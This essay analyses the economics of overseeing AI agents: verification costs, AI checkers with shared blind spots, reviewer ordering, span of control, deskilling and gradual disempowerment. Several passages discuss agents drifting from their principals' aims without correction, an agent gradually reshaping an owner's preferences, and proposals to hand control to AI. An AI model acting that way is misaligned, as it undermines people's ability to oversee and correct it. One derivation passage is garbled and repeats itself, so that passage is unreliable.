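A principal who bears the loss from an agent's bad deal has good reason to check the deal before it binds her. But agents can make deals much faster than people can read them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this mismatch will shape the whole economy. In their model, the cost of doing work falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience, which are much harder to increase.

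### A race between doing and checking

Catalini and colleagues line up all tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1, and compare two costs for each:

cost of having an agent do the task = i/K

cost of having a person check it = w × t/S.

Here K is computing power combined with the knowledge agents can draw on, w is the wage, t is the time before a mistake shows, and S is the checker's experience. A firm uses an agent if the first cost is below the wage. It can afford the check if the second cost is below a budget, B. A task is safe to delegate if it meets both conditions.

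Suppose the biscuit-tin firm's purchasing manager earns $60 an hour and has three times a beginner's experience (S = 3), and the firm can spend up to $100 on checking a task. If an invoice doesn't match a delivery, the mistake shows within two hours, so the check costs $40. A bad choice of mill may not show for a month, or 160 working hours, so checking it costs $3,200. If a beginner on the same pay takes over, even the invoice costs $120 to check, which is over the firm's limit.

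The two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from the tin factory.

| | A person can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent does it cheaply | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices to deliveries | Runaway risk zone: choosing a mill for three years |
| A person does it more cheaply | Human artisan zone: repairing a stamping die | Pure tacit zone: winning back a customer's trust |

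The formula includes a cost for the whole wait, although the manager can do other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues reason that she is answerable for the outcome until it is known. But the cost of being answerable should depend mostly on how much the firm could lose, which the formula leaves out. Delay probably does make checking harder, though not in strict proportion to its length.

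Suppose agents are the cheaper choice for 80 of 100 tasks, and people can afford to check 50 of the 100, including 40 of the agents' tasks. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between 80 and 50 the measurability gap, which here is 30. But agents do 40 tasks that people can't afford to check, because ten of the 50 tasks people can check are ones that agents don't do.

Much unchecked work may still be good. The model counts the harmful part as

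misdirected work = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can check, and τ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agents' behaviour matches what their principals want. If agents do 1,000 jobs, people can check half of them and τ is 0.9, then 50 jobs' worth of work is misdirected. If the agents double their output and people still check only 500 jobs, the figure triples to 150. The model also assumes that τ falls unless people keep correcting the agents, and that it falls faster as the gap widens.

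A firm may skip a worthwhile check when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a check costs $600 and prevents an expected loss of $800. A firm that bears the whole loss pays for the check. If half of the loss falls on its customers, checking saves the firm only $400, so it doesn't check. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would both give the firm a reason to check.

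They predict that pay for work with measurable results will fall toward the cost of computing, and that people who can check agents and answer for the results will earn more. In firms, people would set the aim, machines would do the work and a few experts would approve it. These experts would work mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm, such as in health care or finance. Even there, hiring the best expert may not make checking cheaper. If she works twice as fast as a colleague but costs three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

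Catalini and colleagues illustrate these paths with curves but don't estimate them from data. Their conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that people have to do the checking.

### AI that checks AI

If AI can check AI, the cost of verification should also fall as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in their model but call it an illusion of safety, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. They represent this risk with a penalty that makes agents drift from their principals' aims much faster, though they assume the size of the penalty rather than measure it.

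A second AI checker adds little if it shares many of the first one's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of contracts. If two checkers each independently catch 90 percent of mistakes, 1 percent of contracts are still wrong after the first check and 0.1 percent after the second. If instead half of the mistakes are invisible to both checkers, and each independently catches 90 percent of the rest, 5.5 percent of contracts are still wrong after the first check and 5.05 percent after the second. Further checks of the same kind would catch almost none of the remaining mistakes.

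Project Vend's AI chief executive probably had this problem, since it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised. But Catalini and colleagues recognise that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find. AI can probably take over most of the checking where a reliable test exists, but no test can show today whether a mill will still be reliable in three years.

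People can also check an AI checker's work by sampling the contracts it has passed. If an expert examines 299 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the passed contracts contain a mistake. The sample she needs is about the same size whether the firm signs 10,000 contracts a year or 10 million. The time people spend checking therefore doesn't have to grow in step with the agents' output, which weakens the case that human checking will increasingly limit how much agents can do.

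*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets rules for when to release an AI's answer and when to send it to an expert, and derives a lower limit on the expert effort that safe delegation requires. That effort depends on how good the AI is. In the contract example, a system that gets 0.1 percent of contracts wrong passes the test about three times in four. A system that gets 0.5 percent wrong also meets the 1 percent limit but fails the test more than three times in four, so the firm would need a larger sample to approve it.

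Sampling is much less useful against rare disasters. If one contract in 10,000 would bankrupt the firm, a sample of 299 has a 97 percent chance of containing no such contract. Sampling also can't help with mistakes that even the expert would not yet recognise.

### What people do while an agent works

Programmers were among the first to give agents long tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In those sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but about 20 percent of those about how to do it.

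A typical session had about four exchanges. On average, each instruction led to about 10 actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, a user would need ten minutes to read that output. The figures measure who made the decisions, not how closely users read the output.

Claude also rated how well each user understood the task. Experts let the agent do more between instructions, about 12 actions compared with about 5 for novices, yet they got better results. Novices' sessions reached verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 percent and everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent.

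These results fit the idea that experience makes oversight easier. But the small difference between intermediate users and experts suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is usually enough, so competent checkers may be less scarce than Catalini and colleagues fear. The ratings call for some caution because they depend partly on whether the user or Claude corrected the other, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice. Programming is also unusually easy to check, since a failed test shows a mistake within seconds.

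People may extend their trust quickly. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports field experiments on teamwork in which people who praised their AI partner's work then handed more of the task over to it. Praise did not have this effect in teams of two people. Among the 1,222 people with AI partners, those who left more of the writing to the AI produced text that raters liked better, but their images were no better. More trust was therefore reasonable for the text, but an AI's good writing is little reason to trust it with images.

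### Fact-checkers who overruled a better adviser

To find out whether people improve on an AI's decisions, researchers need tasks with known answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online workers judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The workers could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. GPT-4o, which could not search the web, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

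In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. The researchers used the results to predict which division of labour would work best, then tested five arrangements on new participants. The table shows the results for these five arrangements and the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decided | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
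| People who saw a rough version with three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People with the AI's help did about as well as the AI alone. They scored 73.5 percent in the first stage, slightly ahead of the AI, and were a percentage point behind it in this one. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it put the probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and left the rest to people. This did better than the AI alone or people with its help, and it reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to about 20.

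People helped most when the AI was least certain. When it gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, they were right 62 percent of the time. When it was confident, they overruled it too often, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI's estimate its proper weight would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was completely unsure about, but this had little effect on their accuracy.

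In an August 2026 revision, the researchers combined estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model that can search the web, with the earlier data on how people respond to AI advice. They estimated that Sol would get 86.4 percent of the answers right by itself, people who saw its estimates would get 83.0 percent, and the best division of labour would get 86.7 percent. Under that division, people would decide 13.9 percent of the cases but raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The AI's lead may be larger than these figures suggest, because when the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 were on statements with a wrong or ambiguous official answer. On the other hand, people might learn to defer more to a better model.

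Other experiments had similar results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people who checked facts with an AI's help got 66 percent right, while the AI alone got 70 percent. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) found that it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance, unless people's mistakes in using the AI can be corrected. Unlike the online workers, the radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight.

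These results give a firm a reason not to have a person approve everything an agent does. A manager's time is better used on the cases where the agent is unsure, provided that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's estimates because they had thousands of statements with known answers. When a purchasing agent reports that it is "90 percent sure" about a mill, the firm can't know how far to trust that figure until it has seen how many similar choices worked out.

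### Who should look last

When a person and an AI both review the same work, a firm has to decide who goes last. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, models reviewers who can correct earlier mistakes but may also introduce new ones. The reviewer with the higher value of

share of mistakes corrected ÷ share of sound work spoiled

should have the final say.

Suppose 30 percent of draft contracts are wrong. A person fixes 60 percent of the wrong drafts and spoils 5 percent of the sound ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 12. An AI fixes 80 percent and spoils 4 percent, so its ratio is 20. The table shows the percentage of drafts that are wrong at each point.

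| Order | At the start | After the first review | After the second review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, then AI | 30% | 15.5% | 6.5% |
| AI, then person | 30% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

To see where the rule comes from, let c be the share of mistakes that a reviewer corrects and n the share of sound drafts that the reviewer spoils. A review changes the share of wrong drafts from W to W(1 − c) + (1 − W)n. Working this out for both orders and subtracting gives

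When a person and an AI check an agent's work one after the other, their order can affect how often the final result is wrong. Suppose each checker has a fixed probability c of correcting a wrong result and a fixed probability n of making a right result wrong. The probability of a wrong final result with the AI last, minus that probability with the person last, is then (c of the person × n of the AI) − (c of the AI × n of the person). If this difference is positive, putting the person last produces fewer errors.

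This is negative exactly when the AI has the higher ratio, so the AI should go last only in that case. The initial share of wrong drafts cancels out, so it doesn't affect the best order.

The last reviewer need not be the one who removes the most mistakes. In the better order, the AI goes last, though it reduces the share of wrong drafts by only 9 percentage points, compared with the person's 14.5. Most drafts are sound by then, so it matters more to avoid adding mistakes. *Optimal Integration* likewise finds that early reviewers focus on correcting mistakes, while later ones work harder and focus on not adding any. A cautious person who fixed only 30 percent of mistakes but spoiled just 1 percent of sound drafts would have a ratio of 30 and should go last, which would leave 7.1 percent of drafts wrong, compared with 7.5 percent if the AI went last.

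The ratio counts all mistakes equally and doesn't reflect who is responsible for them. In the first example, when the AI goes last, more than half of the drafts that end up wrong are ones the AI spoiled after the person had approved them. The firm would have to honour terms that none of its staff had seen. It could have the AI only flag problems, but then the person would make the final changes and might again spoil sound drafts. For minor purchases, the more accurate order is probably worth the risk. For a three-year contract, a firm might reasonably accept a few more errors to know what it has signed.

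### Matching authority to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes deciding separately for each task how much authority to delegate. It considers, among other things, how hard the result is to check (verifiability) and how far it can be undone (reversibility). Sending an email, for example, is harder to reverse than drafting one. Work that is hard to check needs either expensive supervision or an agent with a strong record, and acts that nobody can undo need stricter limits.

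The tin maker could let an agent compare quotes without supervision, because anyone can check the figures and nothing happens until someone places an order. A large payment is easy to check but hard to recover, so a person or program should check it before the agent sends it. Choosing a mill for three years is hard both to check and to undo, so the manager could place a small trial order first, which would reveal late deliveries within weeks and commit the firm to little.

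She could also pay for a right to cancel. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the agent's contract costs the firm $40,000 more than hers would have, and that cancelling would cut this loss to $5,000. The right to cancel is then worth up to $700, but only if she would discover the mistake in time to cancel.

The DeepMind researchers expect the right amount of supervision to vary with circumstances, and note that closely supervising an agent on a critical task may cost more than having a person do the task. They also warn about long chains of delegation. An owner tells one agent to cut costs, that agent tells another to get better terms from suppliers, and a third threatens to drop a repair workshop that the owner has known for twenty years. Each agent accepts a request that breaks no rule. The researchers therefore want agents to question a request or ask a person when the context makes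 the request ambiguous, even if it is technically allowed.

### Blame without control

The number of people one manager can supervise is called the "span of control", and *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes it as crucial for AI agents too. Suppose each agent makes 20 decisions a day, and each decision takes three minutes to check. A manager working eight hours can supervise eight agents. If the firm gives her 40, she has 36 seconds for each decision. She can still approve all 800 decisions each day, but she won't know what she is approving in most cases.

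If one of those contracts goes wrong, her name is on it. The DeepMind researchers warn against making a person take the blame for an outcome she had no real power to change. This arrangement suits a firm that wants someone to hold responsible, and it may look like careful oversight to a court or regulator. To have real control, she would need enough time and information to judge the decision, the power to stop it, and a boss who doesn't punish her for causing a delay.

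With 36 seconds, the manager would also depend on the agent's own summary. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that a veto can be of little use in this position. In its model, developers reward an AI adviser for advice that seems helpful at the time, regardless of the outcome, so the adviser may stress an option's surprising features over its typical ones. In one example, a rational user gains nothing from the adviser, even though everything it tells her is accurate. The manager could protect herself by reading the original messages and rejected offers for a random sample of contracts. Checking only the final terms may not be enough, since the people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

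### Keeping checkers in practice

Supervisors learn to recognise a bad contract largely by having negotiated contracts themselves. If agents take over that work, fewer people learn. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and describe the level at which experience settles as

S = (time spent on ordinary work + time spent on practice) ÷ the rate at which experience fades.

Suppose a buyer spends 60 percent of her time on ordinary contracts, and her experience fades at 10 percent a year. Her experience settles at the equivalent of 6 years of full-time contract work. If agents leave her only a third of those contracts, it falls to 2 years, and the cost of each check triples if her pay stays the same. To keep her experience at 6 years, she would have to spend 40 percent of her time on practice.

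As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson and others that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to others. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work. The finding concerns beginners' jobs, and any shortage of experts would appear only years later.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model, suggests that people could also practice with AI to gain years of experience in months. Pilots train on simulators for a similar reason. But Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, an agent can learn to do it too. Simulated practice is therefore least adequate for the unusual cases in which a firm most needs an experienced person.

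*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some real tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep their skills. If the tin maker signs 200 small contracts a year, its buyers could negotiate 20 of them without an agent. At five hours each and $60 an hour, this would cost $6,000 a year. If the firm picks the 20 at random, it also learns whether its agents get better terms than its buyers do.

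Correcting an agent's contracts keeps a buyer in practice, but each correction can become training data for the agent's next version and may help to replace her. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". She has little reason to withhold her corrections, since another expert would probably sell similar ones. Her employer has reason to hesitate before spending the $6,000 to train her, because a competitor can hire her afterward.

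## Whether the human part lasts as agents improve

A buyer whose corrections help train the agent replacing her may wonder what work will be left for her. Four arguments address this question, but they concern different aspects of the human role. For example, a person can keep a job that doesn't pay enough to live on, or keep the right to sign contracts but have little influence over their terms.

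### Work that saves computing power

The economic case for lasting human work rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Applying it to agents assumes that computing power is limited, that agents use some of it for every task, and that people can do some of the same tasks. A person who does one of these tasks frees computing power for something else, so a firm has a reason to pay her.

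Suppose an agent can negotiate ten contracts or plan ten production runs with an hour of computing, while a worker can negotiate two contracts or plan one run in an hour. The agent is better at both, but the worker is less far behind at contracts. In an eight-hour day she can negotiate 16 contracts, which frees 1.6 hours of computing. Planning production would free only 0.8 hours. If an hour of computing costs $100, the firm gains by hiring her to negotiate at any wage below $160 a day.

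If the price of computing falls to $10 an hour while her living costs stay the same, the 1.6 hours she frees each day are worth only $16. Comparative advantage still gives the firm a reason to employ her, but she can't live on the most the firm would pay.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power grows without bound and that people have learned how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. He suggests that bottlenecks may include energy, logistics and decision making, and that crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

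In Restrepo's model, agents end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. The amount of work people can do is fixed, so any bottleneck left to them alone would hold back the rest of the economy. If decision making is a bottleneck, agents will end up doing it too.

The most a worker can earn in the long run is

A × c,

where c is the computing power needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work she can do, and A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. In the example, c is 0.2 hours of computing for each hour she works. Someone who does the same work as agents earns exactly this amount. Someone in supplementary work that firms leave to people earns less, since otherwise firms would automate it. A settles above zero, so wages do too, but they don't grow with the economy, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

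Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By the lower estimate, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If computing power doubled every year, the computers would catch up in a little over 16 years, and ten years later brains would supply about 0.1 percent of the combined capacity. Replicating a particular job may take much more or much less computing than these figures suggest, but that would affect the timing of this shift more than its direction.

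Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider this benefit "much less assured". They point out that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's economy already has some. They also suggest that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid what they contribute.

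Another weakness, which Restrepo acknowledges, is that people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Suppose 100 farmers grow food worth $4 million a year on land that costs them $1 million in rent, which leaves $30,000 each. If data centres and solar farms push the rent up to $3.5 million, each farmer is left with $5,000. Farmers who own their land would be better off than before, because they could rent it out at the higher price. How well people live in such an economy may therefore depend more on their property than on their skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that wages could fall below subsistence if AI labour grows faster than factories and infrastructure.

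### When computing power is plentiful

Saving computing power is worth nothing if there is more of it than anyone can use. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that pay then depends on autonomy, meaning whether AI can finish a job without any human action.

| | Who earns the income | What happens to workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power is scarce | Owners of computing power, and workers | Everyone has work, either saving computing power or solving what AI can't |
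| Plentiful, and every job needs a person | Workers | Everyone has work, and pay differences narrow |
| Plentiful, and AI is autonomous | Mostly owners of the scarce opportunities for using AI | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the rest handle exceptions |

Garicano's example of the middle case is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI was beating them on some tests. Yet by 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Garicano's explanation is that hospitals keep a person involved in each case because real cases vary and somebody has to be liable. A law that made a person responsible for every contract could protect negotiators' incomes in the same way. But some negotiators might then be paid well to sign contracts they had barely considered.

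In Garicano's model, even autonomous AI need not put people out of work if firms keep finding new uses for it. Suppose solving a problem is worth $100 and an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, so an attempt is worth $90 on average. Before the agent can start, someone has to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and arrange to check the result. If this preparation costs $30, firms will keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again and earns $60 a task. People can then earn something by saving computing power. If the preparation costs $95, firms create no new tasks, and the agents take over the existing ones. Expensive checking therefore makes mass unemployment more likely in this model, whereas it raises expert checkers' pay in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

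The argument from comparative advantage would gain support if firms kept hiring people for tasks that agents could do, at wages that rose and fell with the price of computing. It would lose support if a lot of computing power stood idle while people willing to do those tasks for low pay could find no work.

### Organisations that change more slowly than software

People may also keep their role because firms, courts and regulators take a long time to reorganise around agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but society to change only as fast as people and organisations adapt. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

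They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work of coordinating an economy is also open-ended, including choosing a long-term supplier.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent beings, and expected more and more jobs to consist of directing AI. Programmers' use of Claude Code fits this prediction so far, since people made most of the decisions about what to do but few about how to do it.

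However, a slow change can still be complete. Kapoor and his co-authors don't want to keep every obstacle to change. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, people will lose some of the time that slow institutions now give them.

New firms can also avoid having to reorganise an old one. A company that starts with 1 percent of a market and increases its share by half every year has 58 percent after ten years, even if none of its competitors changes. But it still has to win customers and satisfy the same regulators as everyone else. Building a business around an agent from the start doesn't ensure success, as Andon Market's losses showed.

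If the argument is right, firms that already have very capable agents should still take many years to change who makes their decisions. If new firms with hardly any staff took over whole industries within a few years, that would be evidence against it. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to repeat the research test with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, that will weaken one reason for expecting people to keep open-ended work.

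### How competition can hollow out the right to decide

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could keep their formal rights and still lose control. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because companies and governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If agents do the work, that need largely disappears. People also have less influence through strikes and spending, because a strike does little harm to an employer that can replace the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.

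The process can begin with sensible decisions. Suppose the biscuit-tin firm earns 3 cents on each dollar of sales after spending 2 cents on human review of its agents' contracts. A competitor stops reviewing and lowers its prices by 2 percent. At those prices, the tin maker would earn 1 cent if she kept reviewing and 3 cents if she stopped, so she stops. Young people then see no future in reviewing contracts and train for something else. Five years later, she wants to bring the reviews back and still has the right to, but experienced reviewers are so rare that it would cost her 4 cents on the dollar, which she can't afford.

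Nobody in this example planned to take power from her, and her agents may have followed every instruction. The pressure to drop reviews depends on their costing the firm more than they save. If unreviewed contracts regularly ruined firms, those that kept their reviewers would have a competitive advantage, but they have no such advantage when the losses fall on customers or neighbours.

Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to governments. They point out that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would keep people fed, but it would make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. The comparison with oil is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though its government still relies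 on its citizens' work and taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out organised resistance. He argues that its feedback loops only make the problem worse, while real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections than the United States. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, likewise replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

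These objections make a smooth, worldwide loss of control less likely, but they don't remove the pressure. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but worry that governments would have less reason to respond to it. They add that countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't. But a large market such as the European Union could weaken that pressure by requiring foreign firms to follow its rules if they want to sell there.

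The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that people could deal with such problems as they arise. That works when people notice a problem while they can still fix it, but the tin maker noticed hers only when she wanted her reviewers back.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, what share of major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much it spends without supervision. Such figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could reverse the delegation. Attempts to reverse it would be better evidence. eBay, for instance, bans agents from placing orders without human review. The argument looks weaker if companies and countries with rules like this prosper, and stronger if they keep dropping the rules because competitors without them are winning.

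### Whose interests count

The last argument doesn't depend on what agents can do. An agent may be very good at finding cheap tinplate, and may even suggest that the firm aim for reliable deliveries instead. But someone also has to decide how to weigh the owner's income against her employees' jobs, and skill at buying tinplate doesn't give an agent the authority to decide that. Similarly, a surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent.

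Some people think humanity would do better to hand control to AI. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and refusing to give control to an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what people want, could be a grave mistake. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites one writer's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports such a handover. He also reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or his company supports it. Williams opposes a handover and doubts the denial.

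The case for handing decisions to agents is strongest where people judge badly by their own standards. An agent might remind the tin maker of a forgotten promise to her staff. But calling an AI aligned assumes that someone has settled whose wishes it should serve. If she wants to move the factory and her staff want it to stay, an agent could propose a compromise, but its intelligence would not entitle it to impose one.

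However, this argument alone doesn't show that people should have a part in running the economy, because an economy could serve them well and leave them nothing to decide. A child's interests, for example, count fully even though her parents make most of the decisions. The argument needs a further premise, such as that people discover what they want partly by choosing, or that people who can't refuse can't rely on being treated well. Both premises are plausible, but the first applies better to choosing a home than to buying tinplate. Even if people ought to decide, competition may still take the decisions away from them.

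### Someone who always accepts

Suppose the tin maker accepted all 200 of her agent's proposals last year, including one to move the factory to a cheaper town, although she had once wanted to keep it where her staff live. Her record doesn't show whether she still sets the firm's goals. She may have changed her mind, the agent may understand her so well that she has no reason to refuse, or she may approve whatever it sends her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, distinguishes disempowerment from deference, so a habit of accepting advice doesn't by itself show that she has lost control.

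She could test herself by asking a colleague to mix in ten proposals that conflict with goals she wrote down a year earlier. The firm wouldn't carry these out even if she approved them. If she rejects nine, she probably did agree with the 200 proposals she approved. If she accepts nine and can't say what changed her mind, she is only approving goals that the agent chooses for the firm.

She could also tell the agent that she now cares more about free time than about growth. If it then proposes shorter hours and fewer new customers, the business is still run according to what she wants, even if she never rejects a proposal. The agent would have real authority over most decisions but would use it for her ends.

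Neither test would catch an agent that had gradually changed what she wants. If it has described her staff as a cost for years, she may sincerely rank the move to the cheaper town first, in writing, and reject any proposal to stay. Friends and newspapers change people's minds too, so a change alone doesn't prove manipulation. It would help to know whether she still approved of the change after learning how it happened, and whether owners who used other agents, or none, had changed similarly.

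The same drift could affect a whole economy even while people still take part in every decision. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will probably have to compete with teams that combine people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could move away from what people want.

No discovery about agents' abilities could refute the claim that people's interests are what count, but evidence can help show whether people actually set the economy's goals. If millions of people came to prefer shorter working hours to more goods, and had the money and votes to act on that preference, production and working hours should change. If neither changed, people would no longer be setting the goals, no matter how many of them still signed contracts.
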